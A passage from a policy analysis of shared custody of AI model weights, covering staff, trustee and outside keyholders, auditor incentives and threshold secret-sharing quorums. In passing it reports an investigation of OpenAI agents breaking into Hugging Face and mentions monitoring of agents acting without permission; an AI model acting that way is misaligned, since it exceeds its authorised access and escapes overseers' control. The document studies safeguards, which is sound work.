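Safety staff are the employees most likely to understand a dangerous request, but leadership can cut their jobs by reorganising. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for very capable AI. It disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026.

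OpenAI moved many of the staff affected by reorganisation to other teams and continued to do safety research, so the reorganisation isn't proof of hostility to safety. But if a key share belonged to the head of a named team, leadership could take it back by abolishing the team, whatever its reasons.

Also in May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. The agreement also forbade those who signed to mention that it existed, and those who refused could lose stock they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on AI governance, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the report, Altman apologised. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned stock and wouldn't do so, and it released most former employees from the promise.

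The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. The contrast with the 747 who had openly supported the chief executive seven months earlier is hard to dismiss, even though the two letters asked for very different things.

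The law has since improved. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate. Contracts can't forbid such reports, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

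The act's protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a keyholder who is an engineer elsewhere in the company might not qualify. It protects employees who report a danger, but a keyholder may need to refuse a request without reporting anything.

There may be a way to extend it. The same act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover how they protect unreleased weights from insiders as well as outsiders. If a company put its custody rules in the framework, breaking them would probably break state law. California already forbids employers to punish people for refusing to take part in a violation of state law. No court seems to have tested this combination, and even if it works, an employee might wait years for compensation.

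### Protection from dismissal

German employment law does more to protect the job itself. Employees can elect a works council to represent them, and its members sometimes have to oppose the employer who pays them. An employer can normally dismiss a member only for a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice, and the works council must consent beforehand. If it refuses or doesn't reply, the employer must get a labour court's consent instead, and the member stays employed in the meantime.

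The protection against ordinary dismissal continues for a year after a member's term ends, which discourages employers from waiting until the term is over to dismiss them. If the employer closes a member's department, it has to move them to another one where possible. OpenAI's safety researchers had no comparable guarantee when their teams closed.

European data protection law offers another model. It requires many organisations to have a data protection officer, often an employee, who checks how they handle personal information. The employer can't tell the officer how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The obvious weakness is that an employer who wants to remove or punish the officer can give another reason.

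In 2018, a German company, Leistritz, dismissed its data protection officer less than six months after appointing her, explaining that it was reorganising and would outsource the work. German law is stricter than EU law and allows such officers to be dismissed only for a serious cause. In 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that member states may add this protection, as long as it doesn't keep in place an officer who can't do the job properly. Germany's Federal Labour Court then held that the dismissal was void.

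The courts were less sympathetic to a data protection officer at the chip maker X-FAB Dresden who also chaired the works council. The European court ruled in 2023 that a data protection officer shouldn't have another role that involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. The German court then upheld his removal because the two roles conflicted.

Safety researchers could have a similar conflict, since they often have good reasons to use a model without safeguards. A keyholder from a safety team would sometimes have to rule on a request from their own manager. In such cases, they should have to step aside and let a screened alternate from another team decide.

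An AI company in California could write most of these protections into a keyholder's contract:

- The company can dismiss, demote or transfer a staff keyholder only for serious misconduct, and only after an outside arbitrator agrees.
- The keyholder's pay and stock continue while the arbitrator decides.
- The protection lasts for at least a year after the keyholder gives up the key share.
- If the company closes the keyholder's team, it has to offer them a comparable job.

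The company would still need to be able to suspend a suspected spy's access to its buildings and computers immediately, but the suspension needn't transfer the key share to someone leadership prefers. A contract also can't protect a whole career, because managers can stop offering a difficult employee interesting work, and other AI companies may hear about the refusal.

### Anthropic's staff vote

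凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report of a TechCrunch article, describes the formal part Anthropic has given its employees in governing the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four directors, one of whom is a "designated" director. When the trust nominates this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and refer the decision to a vote of employees.

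Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, so leadership has a say in when employees vote. The vote mainly restrains the trust, because it doesn't apply to the founders' three directors.

Suppose the designated director starts to side with those three, giving them a majority. The trust tries to remove the director, the committee objects, and employees vote to keep the director. The trust would still have the right to choose most of the board, but could no longer use it to regain a majority unless it had grounds to allege misconduct. This may be part of what Mowshowitz meant by founders and employees overruling the trust.

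凤凰网 relays a comparison with OpenAI in 2023 and suggests that Anthropic has formalized the power staff used there. A vote on one director is calmer than a threat of mass resignation, so in that respect the change is an improvement. The vote might also go against leadership, because many people join Anthropic out of worry about AI and could support the trust if it explained itself well. The voting rules would matter, especially whether the ballot is secret and whether the trust can address employees directly.

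But the company's leaders hire the employees who would vote. Palazzolo put Anthropic's staff at around 3,000 in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in December 2023. At least nine in ten of them therefore joined within two and a half years, all under the current chief executive. The research on co-opted boards gives some reason to expect newcomers to defer to whoever was in charge when they arrived, although it covered directors, who have more power and more formal duties than employees.

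A custody scheme at Anthropic shouldn't treat staff and the trust as fully separate groups, since employees can affect who sits on the board that the trust is meant to control. Staff also shouldn't hold so many key shares that they and leadership's allies could form a quorum without anyone else.

### Appointment, election or random selection

If management appoints the staff keyholders, it can choose people who understand the work and keep their keys safe, but it can also choose people who won't refuse its requests. Appointment is acceptable for procedural keyholders who guard against thieves and rogue employees, but it offers little protection against leadership.

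Elected keyholders would have a mandate from their colleagues, and leadership would find it embarrassing to remove them. But an election tends to fill every seat with someone who shares the majority's view. If OpenAI staff had elected three keyholders by majority vote in November 2023, they would probably have chosen three supporters of Altman.

People often worry that elected staff would use their position to bargain for pay. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) tested something close to this in Germany, where the law had required stock corporations to give workers' representatives a third of supervisory board seats. In August 1994, a reform ended this requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while slightly older ones still had to comply. *Labor in the Boardroom* compared companies that incorporated before and after the change and found that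 worker representation had no effect on wages or on the share of income that went to workers. It appeared, if anything, to increase investment.

This is mildly reassuring, but shareholders' representatives could outvote the worker directors, who held a third of the board seats, whereas nobody can outvote a keyholder with a veto. The result could also mean that worker directors had too little influence to change anything. Companies should still forbid keyholders from bringing up pay or working conditions when they decide on a request.

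Random selection preserves minority views better than an election does. If a fifth of eligible employees would refuse an improper request from a popular chief executive, the chance that at least one of three randomly chosen keyholders would refuse is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent, while a majority vote might elect no one who would refuse. Random selection helps much less when few employees are independent. If only 3 percent would refuse, the proportion of OpenAI's staff who hadn't signed the letter by Monday night, the chance falls to about 9 percent.

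Choosing staff purely at random also produces some keyholders who don't want the job or lack the nerve for it. As a workable compromise, an outside body could screen volunteers and draw the keyholders at random from those who pass. Leadership could supply facts about a candidate's security record but should have no veto. Random draws also make it harder to bribe a keyholder in advance. Keyholders who have to exercise judgment would need to come from a pool of people who understand the models, which at most companies would consist largely of safety researchers and senior engineers.

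### When AI does more of the work

The 2023 letter worked because OpenAI couldn't function without the people who signed it. AI companies may come to depend less on their staff. Mowshowitz describes the core business plan in Anthropic's S-1 as "closing the loop", meaning that AI increasingly builds its own successors. If the plan succeeds, employees will have less leverage when they threaten to leave.

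This would make it easier for a board or an outside keyholder to refuse the chief executive, because a staff revolt would be less damaging. But it would also give the chief executive less reason to care whether staff object, and leave fewer people close enough to the work to notice misuse. Anthropic's tenfold growth since late 2023 shows that AI companies can keep hiring rapidly while their models improve, so the change may come late or only in some kinds of work.

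A key share would remain effective after employees lost their bargaining power, so staff who want a formal role in custody should ask for one while the company still depends on them.

Giving key shares to employees would be a weaker safeguard if the remaining staff were few and hand-picked. Choosing a keyholder at random from 40 people whom the chief executive has kept on is barely different from letting the chief executive appoint the keyholder. The custody agreement could set a minimum size for the pool of eligible employees, perhaps half its size when the agreement was signed, and transfer the staff's key shares to an outside body if the pool falls below it. Staff keyholders would also need direct access to records of what the company's AI systems do, since they would no longer hear about it from colleagues. They would probably need AI tools to read those records, and the company's leadership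 shouldn't be able to alter those tools.

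## Giving shares to outside custodians and auditors

An outside organisation can hold a key share without taking any part in running the AI company. Its staff have their own boss and other clients, so they can refuse the AI company's chief executive without losing their jobs. But in most industries, the company being checked chooses and pays the organisation that checks it.

### Who could do it

Software escrow agents already do something similar. A supplier leaves a copy of its program's source code with an agent, who releases it to a business that relies on the program if certain events occur, such as the supplier going bankrupt. If the supplier disputes that an event has occurred, the agent normally keeps the code until an arbitrator or court decides, so agents have experience holding a valuable deposit during a dispute. But under shared custody, they would have to withhold a deposit from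 a supplier that is thriving, rather than release one because a supplier has failed. The contract would have to state that the company's own instruction isn't enough to release the deposit.

Digital asset custodians keep cryptocurrency keys for investment funds and other clients, often in offline vaults, and confirm large transfers through a separate channel. Their standard products would need changing for shared custody of model weights. In one common arrangement, moving the money takes two of three keys and the client holds two, so the custodian helps protect against theft but can't block the client. Custodians can also lose keys. In 2023, Nevada's regulator took the custodian Prime Trust to court, alleging that it had lost access to some customers' wallets and used other customers' money to replace the cryptocurrency in them. Losing a key share would do less damage, because a quorum of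 the other keyholders could issue new shares.

Large audit firms are good at confirming that staff followed a procedure and that the records agree. They also do a lot of business with AI developers. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's business product in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Claude available to more than 470,000 of its employees.

AI evaluation groups are better placed to judge whether a model is dangerous. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) names four: Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue the wrong goals; METR, which measures how well AI agents carry out substantial tasks; Irregular, which works on cybersecurity; and AVERI, which works on auditing.

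Universities have experts in both cryptography and AI, but those experts may want grants or early access to models from the developer. The judge in the 2003 Oracle case had a similar worry about two Stanford professors' ties to their university's donors. A foundation funded by its own investments may be the hardest candidate to pressure, provided it doesn't own stock in AI companies. It would probably have to hire people to do the technical work.

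| Candidate | What it could check | What it could lose by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow agent | Identity, paperwork and the contract's conditions | One client's fees |
| Digital asset custodian | The same, plus the file's fingerprint and destination, at any hour | One client's fees |
| Audit firm | Whether staff followed the rules | Audit, tax and consulting work, and commercial partnerships |
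| Evaluation group | Whether the model is dangerous and the safeguards work | Access to unreleased models, and free computing |
| University | Procedure or substance, depending on the people | Grants, computing credits and jobs for its students |
| Foundation | Little without hired advisers | Little, if its money comes from elsewhere |

The candidates who know the most about AI models also tend to depend most on the companies that build them. This matters less for procedural keyholders, who, like ICANN's volunteers, don't need expertise in AI. An escrow agent or custodian could take that role fairly soon.

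An organisation that holds a key share can also be sold. When Iron Mountain sold its software escrow business to NCC Group in 2021, its clients got a new escrow agent they hadn't chosen. A custody agreement should cancel the share if someone buys the organisation, and should name the people there who decide how to use the share.

### When the company picks and pays its checker

Suppose a custodian charges an AI company $500,000 a year and expects to keep the contract for ten years. Refusing an improper request could cost it $5 million, while agreeing costs nothing unless someone finds out. Other AI companies may also prefer a custodian known to be easy to work with. These incentives can affect the custodian's judgement even if nobody offers a bribe.

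The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The average plant paid about 24,000 rupees for its audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements.

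Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants, left about half under the old rules, and made four changes for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
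- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning the plant or the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat readings showed that 59 percent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit, and the new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent.

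Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Capping a few extreme readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, so the effect on pollution is much less certain than the effect on honesty.

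Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This may be the most important result for shared custody, because it suggests that finding a reputable organisation isn't enough. The same firm may behave differently depending on who chooses and pays it.

Duflo and colleagues tested all four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at once, so there was no randomized comparison group. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support each other, because a well-paid auditor could still take bribes if nobody repeated the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients without random assignment.

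A second team can repeat a pollution reading more easily than it can repeat a decision to unlock a model. The closest substitutes for a repeat reading are planted test requests and reviews of past decisions. Reviews needn't be frequent. If a keyholder approved twelve requests a year without reading them, and a reviewer had a 20 percent chance of reviewing each one, the chance of at least one review that year would be 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93 percent.

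Gujarat's auditors also depended on the regulator to act on their reports, whereas a keyholder can withhold a share. The regulator often acted, and in the year before the experiment it cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants.

### Does reputation keep paid checkers honest?

Bond ratings allow a direct comparison of evaluators paid by different parties. Rating agencies used to charge investors, but later switched to charging the companies that issued the bonds, Moody's in 1970 and S&P in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher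 fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

Because the comparison is with Moody's ratings, a general change in the bond market is unlikely to have caused the rise. But a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies became relatively better and quicker at predicting defaults after issuers began to pay, possibly because issuers tell more to an agency they have hired. Payment could improve a checker's information while biasing its judgement, in which case both studies are right. Keyholders have less need of payment to get information, since they can refuse to cooperate until the company gives them the facts.

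Changing who pays may also only change the direction of the bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports an experiment in which people who rated companies for investors tended to give ratings that suited those investors' positions. A custodian that depended on donations from people alarmed about AI might refuse requests too often.

Defenders of paid checkers reply that reputation keeps them honest. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes this argument as it applies to rating agencies. No agency would risk investors' trust for one client, the argument goes, because its business is worth far more than any single fee. But the paper also cites studies, including the one by Jiang and colleagues, in which who paid affected the ratings.

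Reputation seems to help most when each client is small and outsiders can recognise mistakes. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia in which the gap between issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In the experiment with investor-paid ratings, the bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a bad rating. An escrow agent with thousands of ordinary clients meets the first condition, but hardly any keyholder meets the second, because an improper approval might stay secret for years.

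In 2000, Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms and had as much reputation to lose as any auditor. That year it earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. The damage to Andersen's reputation brought down its own business the next year, too late to protect Enron's shareholders.

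Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up a board to register, inspect and fine the auditors of listed companies. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years. It also moved the choice of auditor from management to a committee of independent directors.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act didn't stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, supported making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally altered auditors' incentives. An AI company could copy Sarbanes-Oxley by letting its independent directors choose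 the custodian. That is better than letting the chief executive choose, but it helps only if the directors are actually independent.

### Who pays AI evaluators, and who lets them in

AI evaluators disagree about whether to take companies' money. METR, a nonprofit, is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier written in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR still uses developers' models for free, through "significant free tokens" from the developers.

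METR's rules also don't cover investors. One of its funders is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. There is no sign that this has affected METR's work, but a custody agreement should cover shareholders as well as companies and their staff.

Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate because, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it wants evaluation to become a well-established industry with fair pay. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in an organisation take no part in evaluating it. These rules are sensible, but an evaluator can still hope for another contract, and that hope probably caused much of the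 damage in Gujarat.

AVERI is newer, having launched in January 2026. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI. Fortune reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, from donors including foundations and some non-executive staff of frontier developers.

Relying on donors can leave an organisation dependent on a few of them. The *Funders* list of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, includes a single $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, in October 2026. A keyholder that relied on one donor for most of its budget would answer to that donor, although the donor probably wouldn't want the model.

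Evaluators can do without fees more easily than they can do without access. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in which METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies would start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains the terms. Each company shared its most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. None had the right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But a company could withhold information about itself from publication, or silently leave the pilot before approving any of it for release.

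METR said it needs good relationships with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

That summer, OpenAI gave two outsiders much more access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week examination of how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents, carried out by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They had access to the company's internal code and documentation and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and METR published an account ten weeks after the work ended.

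The review shows that a frontier developer can open sensitive systems to outsiders when it wants to. But a keyholder needs access that continues even if the company objects. OpenAI granted the access for a fixed period, and nothing in the account suggests that it has to do so again.

The investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face was more limited. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the researchers spent six days at OpenAI and that METR took no payment. One commenter on the report praised the researchers but accused OpenAI of setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has in plane crash investigations.

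Companies have good reasons to be careful, since an evaluator's laptop could be an easier target for spies than their own systems. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, describe developers restricting access over security concerns, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. A key share avoids part of this problem because it reveals nothing about the model. It would also make the company depend on the evaluator, which is unusual. The company could still retaliate by cutting off the evaluator's access to its other models, so a custody agreement should guarantee that access while the evaluator holds the share and for some time afterwards.

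### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire any. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers who sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act promise to have qualified outsiders, whom they appoint themselves, evaluate their riskiest models. There are some exceptions, such as when a developer searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

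California went further in September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that new laws create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, predicts in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms, though Enron's accounting firm approved its misleading accounts. A registry can exclude unqualified auditors, but a company free to choose any registered auditor can still pick the most lenient one.

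Future rules may require outside audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory outside reviews, and CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers proposals from legislators, the executive branch and industry. Letting the industry run its own audit scheme would be risky. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) expect that a voluntary certification programme led by AI companies would probably set weaker security requirements so as not to deter companies from joining.

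Companies' own policies don't fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written commitments of 12 AI companies, and seven got zero for involving internal auditors, let alone outside ones.

### Changing who chooses and pays

Under a pooled levy, every frontier developer would pay into a fund according to a fixed formula, and the fund would pay the keyholders, so no developer would directly pay the keyholders who check it. Sarbanes-Oxley used a levy on listed companies to finance the board that oversees auditors, although not the auditors themselves. That levy is spread across thousands of companies, but there are only five or six frontier developers. One of them might supply 40 percent of the fund and could badly weaken it by leaving, so the levy would have to be a legal obligation or a contract lasting many years.

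Having a third party assign the keyholder comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. An arbitration body or regulator could draw a name at random from a list of screened organisations, perhaps starting with California's registry. But the list may be short once the assigner has removed everyone with commercial ties to the company. If only three names remain, the company can court all three in advance. Assignment would work better for procedural keyholders, because many more organisations could do that job.

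A custodian on a fixed, non-renewable term has no hope of keeping the contract beyond that term. If the company pays for all six years upfront, the custodian in the earlier example no longer risks $5 million by refusing. But term limits are weak on their own. Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and false reports were still common because a lenient firm could move on to other plants. The custodian should also agree not to do any other work for the company during the term or for several years after it.

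An irrevocable endowment gives keyholders the most financial independence, because the company permanently gives up the money. Meta did something similar for its Oversight Board, which rules on disputes over what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, committed $130 million to a trust and said it couldn't take the money back. The trust pays the board's members and staff, and its trustees can't remove a member because of a ruling on content.

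"Endowment" is a slight overstatement, since a university's endowment is supposed to last indefinitely and Facebook expected the $130 million to cover about six years. Meta added $150 million in 2022, but the board's future still depended on whether the company would give more after that. Meta also picked the trustees and the board's first co-chairs, and the co-chairs then helped it choose the other members.

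The board's experience also shows that secure funding doesn't stop a company from bypassing its overseer. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but it can only make recommendations on wider policy. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, and the board complained afterwards that the company had acted hastily. An AI company could similarly bypass a well-funded keyholder by moving its important work to a new model that the custody agreement doesn't cover. To prevent this, the agreement should apply automatically to every model above a stated level of capability.

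A leading developer could afford to fund a permanent endowment. A small custodian with a few engineers, a lawyer and secure premises might spend $4 million a year. If it can safely withdraw 4 percent of its endowment each year, it needs $100 million, which is less than 0.01 percent of the $1.5 trillion valuation Anthropic expects. The endowment shouldn't include shares in any AI company, because the keyholder could then shrink its own budget by refusing a request.

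An endowed custodian is hard to discipline if it becomes careless or refuses every request. Gujarat's auditors also had secure fees, but they knew someone might repeat their readings. An endowed custodian needs similar checks from an organisation that neither it nor the company chose.

A single developer could adopt all of these remedies except the levy, which needs either a law or the agreement of rival companies. It could prepay one six-year term, ask an arbitration body to draw the custodian from a screened list, and have the same body appoint a separate reviewer. This would cost far less than a permanent endowment and would be a reasonable way to test whether outside custody works before making it irrevocable.

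## Setting the size and make-up of the quorum

A company that has found suitable keyholders in several constituencies must still decide how many shares to create, how many to require, and whether one constituency may supply all the required shares. These choices determine how many people leadership would have to win over to misuse a model, and how many absences would delay legitimate work.

### Captures and refusals

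Suppose a company creates n shares and any t of them unlock the model. Leadership can get in once it has captured t keyholders, meaning that they reliably do what it wants. Keyholders can block a request if n − t + 1 of them refuse, since that leaves fewer than t. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so each extra person required for access reduces the number needed to block it by one. In a 4-of-7 scheme, leadership must capture four keyholders to get in, and four must refuse to block a request. In a 6-of-7 scheme, leadership must capture six, but any two people can stop access by refusing, resigning or losing their shares.

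Suppose leadership has a 10 percent chance of capturing each of seven keyholders, independently of the others. Under a 4-of-7 quorum, there are 35 possible sets of four keyholders, so the chance that leadership captures exactly four is 35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³, or about 0.26 percent. Including the chances of capturing five, six or all seven, the total is 0.27 percent, about one in 370.

That figure does not hold if one person appointed all seven keyholders. A chief executive who chose one loyal keyholder probably chose others for the same reason. If there is a 10 percent chance that the chief executive picked only loyalists, the chance of capture is at least 10 percent, even if all seven shares are required. Even a 1 percent chance of seven loyal appointments would add almost four times the risk calculated above.

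### Nine shares in three constituencies

A more realistic assumption is that people in the same constituency tend to act together. In this example, directors, trustees and employees each hold three of nine shares. Leadership has a 10 percent chance of capturing each group, and gets all three members or none. Each group also has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable when a legitimate request arrives, again all or none, perhaps because a court order has stopped its members from acting. What happens to one group doesn't affect the others.

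If any five of the nine shares unlock the model, leadership must capture at least two of the three groups, since each group holds three shares. The chance of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent. Lockout also requires two groups to be absent, because six shares remain if only one is. The chance of lockout is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7 percent. If leadership had to capture the nine people one by one, the chance of reaching five would be only 0.09 percent. Capture is about thirty times more likely because members of a group tend to move together.

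Raising the threshold from five to six changes neither result, because two groups still hold enough shares. Under a constituency rule that requires two keyholders from every group to agree, leadership has to capture all three groups, and the chance of that is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. But the absence of any one group then locks everyone out, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent.

A 7-of-9 rule gives the same two figures here but is easier to get around, because a leader who had captured two whole groups would need only one more person instead of the two required under the constituency rule.

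The better choice depends on how much worse an improper unlocking would be than a lockout. Switching from any 5 of 9 to two from every group lowers capture risk by 2.7 percentage points and raises lockout risk by 13.5 points. If proper and improper requests were equally common, the switch would be worth making if misuse was more than five times as harmful as a lockout. Improper requests are presumably much rarer. If they make up one request in a hundred, misuse has to be about 500 times as harmful. Routine deployment seems unlikely to meet that threshold, because the model has already passed its safety process and a delay may leave customers without a service. A version without safeguards could meet it more easily, because a safety study can usually wait a week and a seizure of power may be impossible to undo.

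The constituency rule also gives small groups a lot of power. Two employees among the nine keyholders could block the company, whereas under a 5-of-9 rule it would take five people. A company that finds this unacceptable could let two groups unlock the model after a 14-day wait, unless the third group objects. Leadership would then need to capture all three groups, or capture two while the third was unavailable for all 14 days. On the same assumptions, the chance of capture is about 0.2 percent and the chance of lockout returns to 0.7 percent, but legitimate users would sometimes have to wait.

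This compromise works very well in theory, but it makes absences risky because silence counts as consent. Leadership could make the request just before a holiday or keep the third group from hearing of it. If it could always do so, the chance of capture would go back up to 2.8 percent. Secret sharing also has no built-in way to measure time, so the company would need a tamper-resistant device, outside leadership's control, to hold a spare copy of each group's part of the key and count the days.

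### Changing the assumptions

Nobody has measured how often leadership captures keyholders, so the 10 percent figure is a placeholder. The table changes one assumption at a time. Each row gives the chance of capture, then the chance of lockout.

| Assumption | Any 5 of 9 | Two from every group |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.8% and 0.7% | 0.1% and 14.3% |
| Employees have a 50% chance of capture | 10% and 0.7% | 0.5% and 14.3% |
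| Directors follow captured trustees half the time | 6.4% and 0.7% | 0.5% and 14.3% |
| An extra 2% chance that one cause captures everyone | 4.7% and 0.7% | 2.1% and 14.3% |
| Each group has only a 1% chance of being unavailable | 2.8% and 0.03% | 0.1% and 3% |
| People are unavailable separately, at 5% each | 2.8% and 0.003% | 0.1% and 2.2% |

The constituency rule helps most when one group is much weaker than the others. Given the OpenAI staff letter of 2023, a 50 percent chance that employees would side with a popular chief executive seems reasonable. If they did, leadership would need only one of the other two groups under a 5-of-9 rule.

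The rule helps much less against a cause that affects every keyholder, such as a single recruiter who secretly works for the chief executive. A 2 percent chance of such a cause accounts for nearly all the remaining risk, and adding more keyholders through the same recruiter would barely reduce it.

The last two rows are more encouraging because a company can limit the effect of absences. If the members of a group live in different places, use different devices and don't travel together, two are rarely absent at once, so when one is away the other two can usually still act. This makes the constituency rule less likely to block a decision because of absences, without making capture any easier.

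### Building the rule into the key

Building a constituency rule into the key is safer than relying on software that an administrator could change. This means splitting the secret into one part per group, with every part needed to reconstruct it, and then sharing each part among that group's members.

The small example from the introduction to secret sharing extends to three groups. The secret is again 5, and only remainders after division by 11 count. Whoever sets up the scheme picks two parts at random, say 9 for the directors and 4 for the trustees. The employees' part must then be 3, because 9 + 4 + 3 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5.

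The directors' part then becomes the starting point of a line with a random slope, say 9 + 2x. The three directors receive its values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

- 9 + 2 = 11, which leaves 0
- 9 + 4 = 13, which leaves 2
- 9 + 6 = 15, which leaves 4

Any two directors can work out the slope and recover the 9, but one director alone learns nothing about it. Trustees and employees receive shares of their own parts in the same way.

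If all six directors and trustees conspire, their parts add up to 13, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. But the employees' part could be any number from 0 to 10, and each possibility gives a different secret, so the six know no more about the secret than a stranger does. If any 5 of the 9 keyholders were enough, the six could recover it.

This method also limits the damage if one director loses a share, because the other two can recover the directors' part and issue new shares. If two lose theirs, nobody can recover that part, and the model stays locked permanently unless another copy of the key exists.

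The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described rules of this kind in the late 1980s and called them compartmented. Soon afterwards, Ernest Brickell showed how to enforce more flexible versions without giving anyone a share larger than the secret. One such version requires five shares, with at least one from every group. If each person has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable, independently of the others, this rule reduces the chance of lockout from 2.2 percent to about 0.04 percent. However, a leader who has captured two groups needs only one person from the third.

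### Ronin's five signatures

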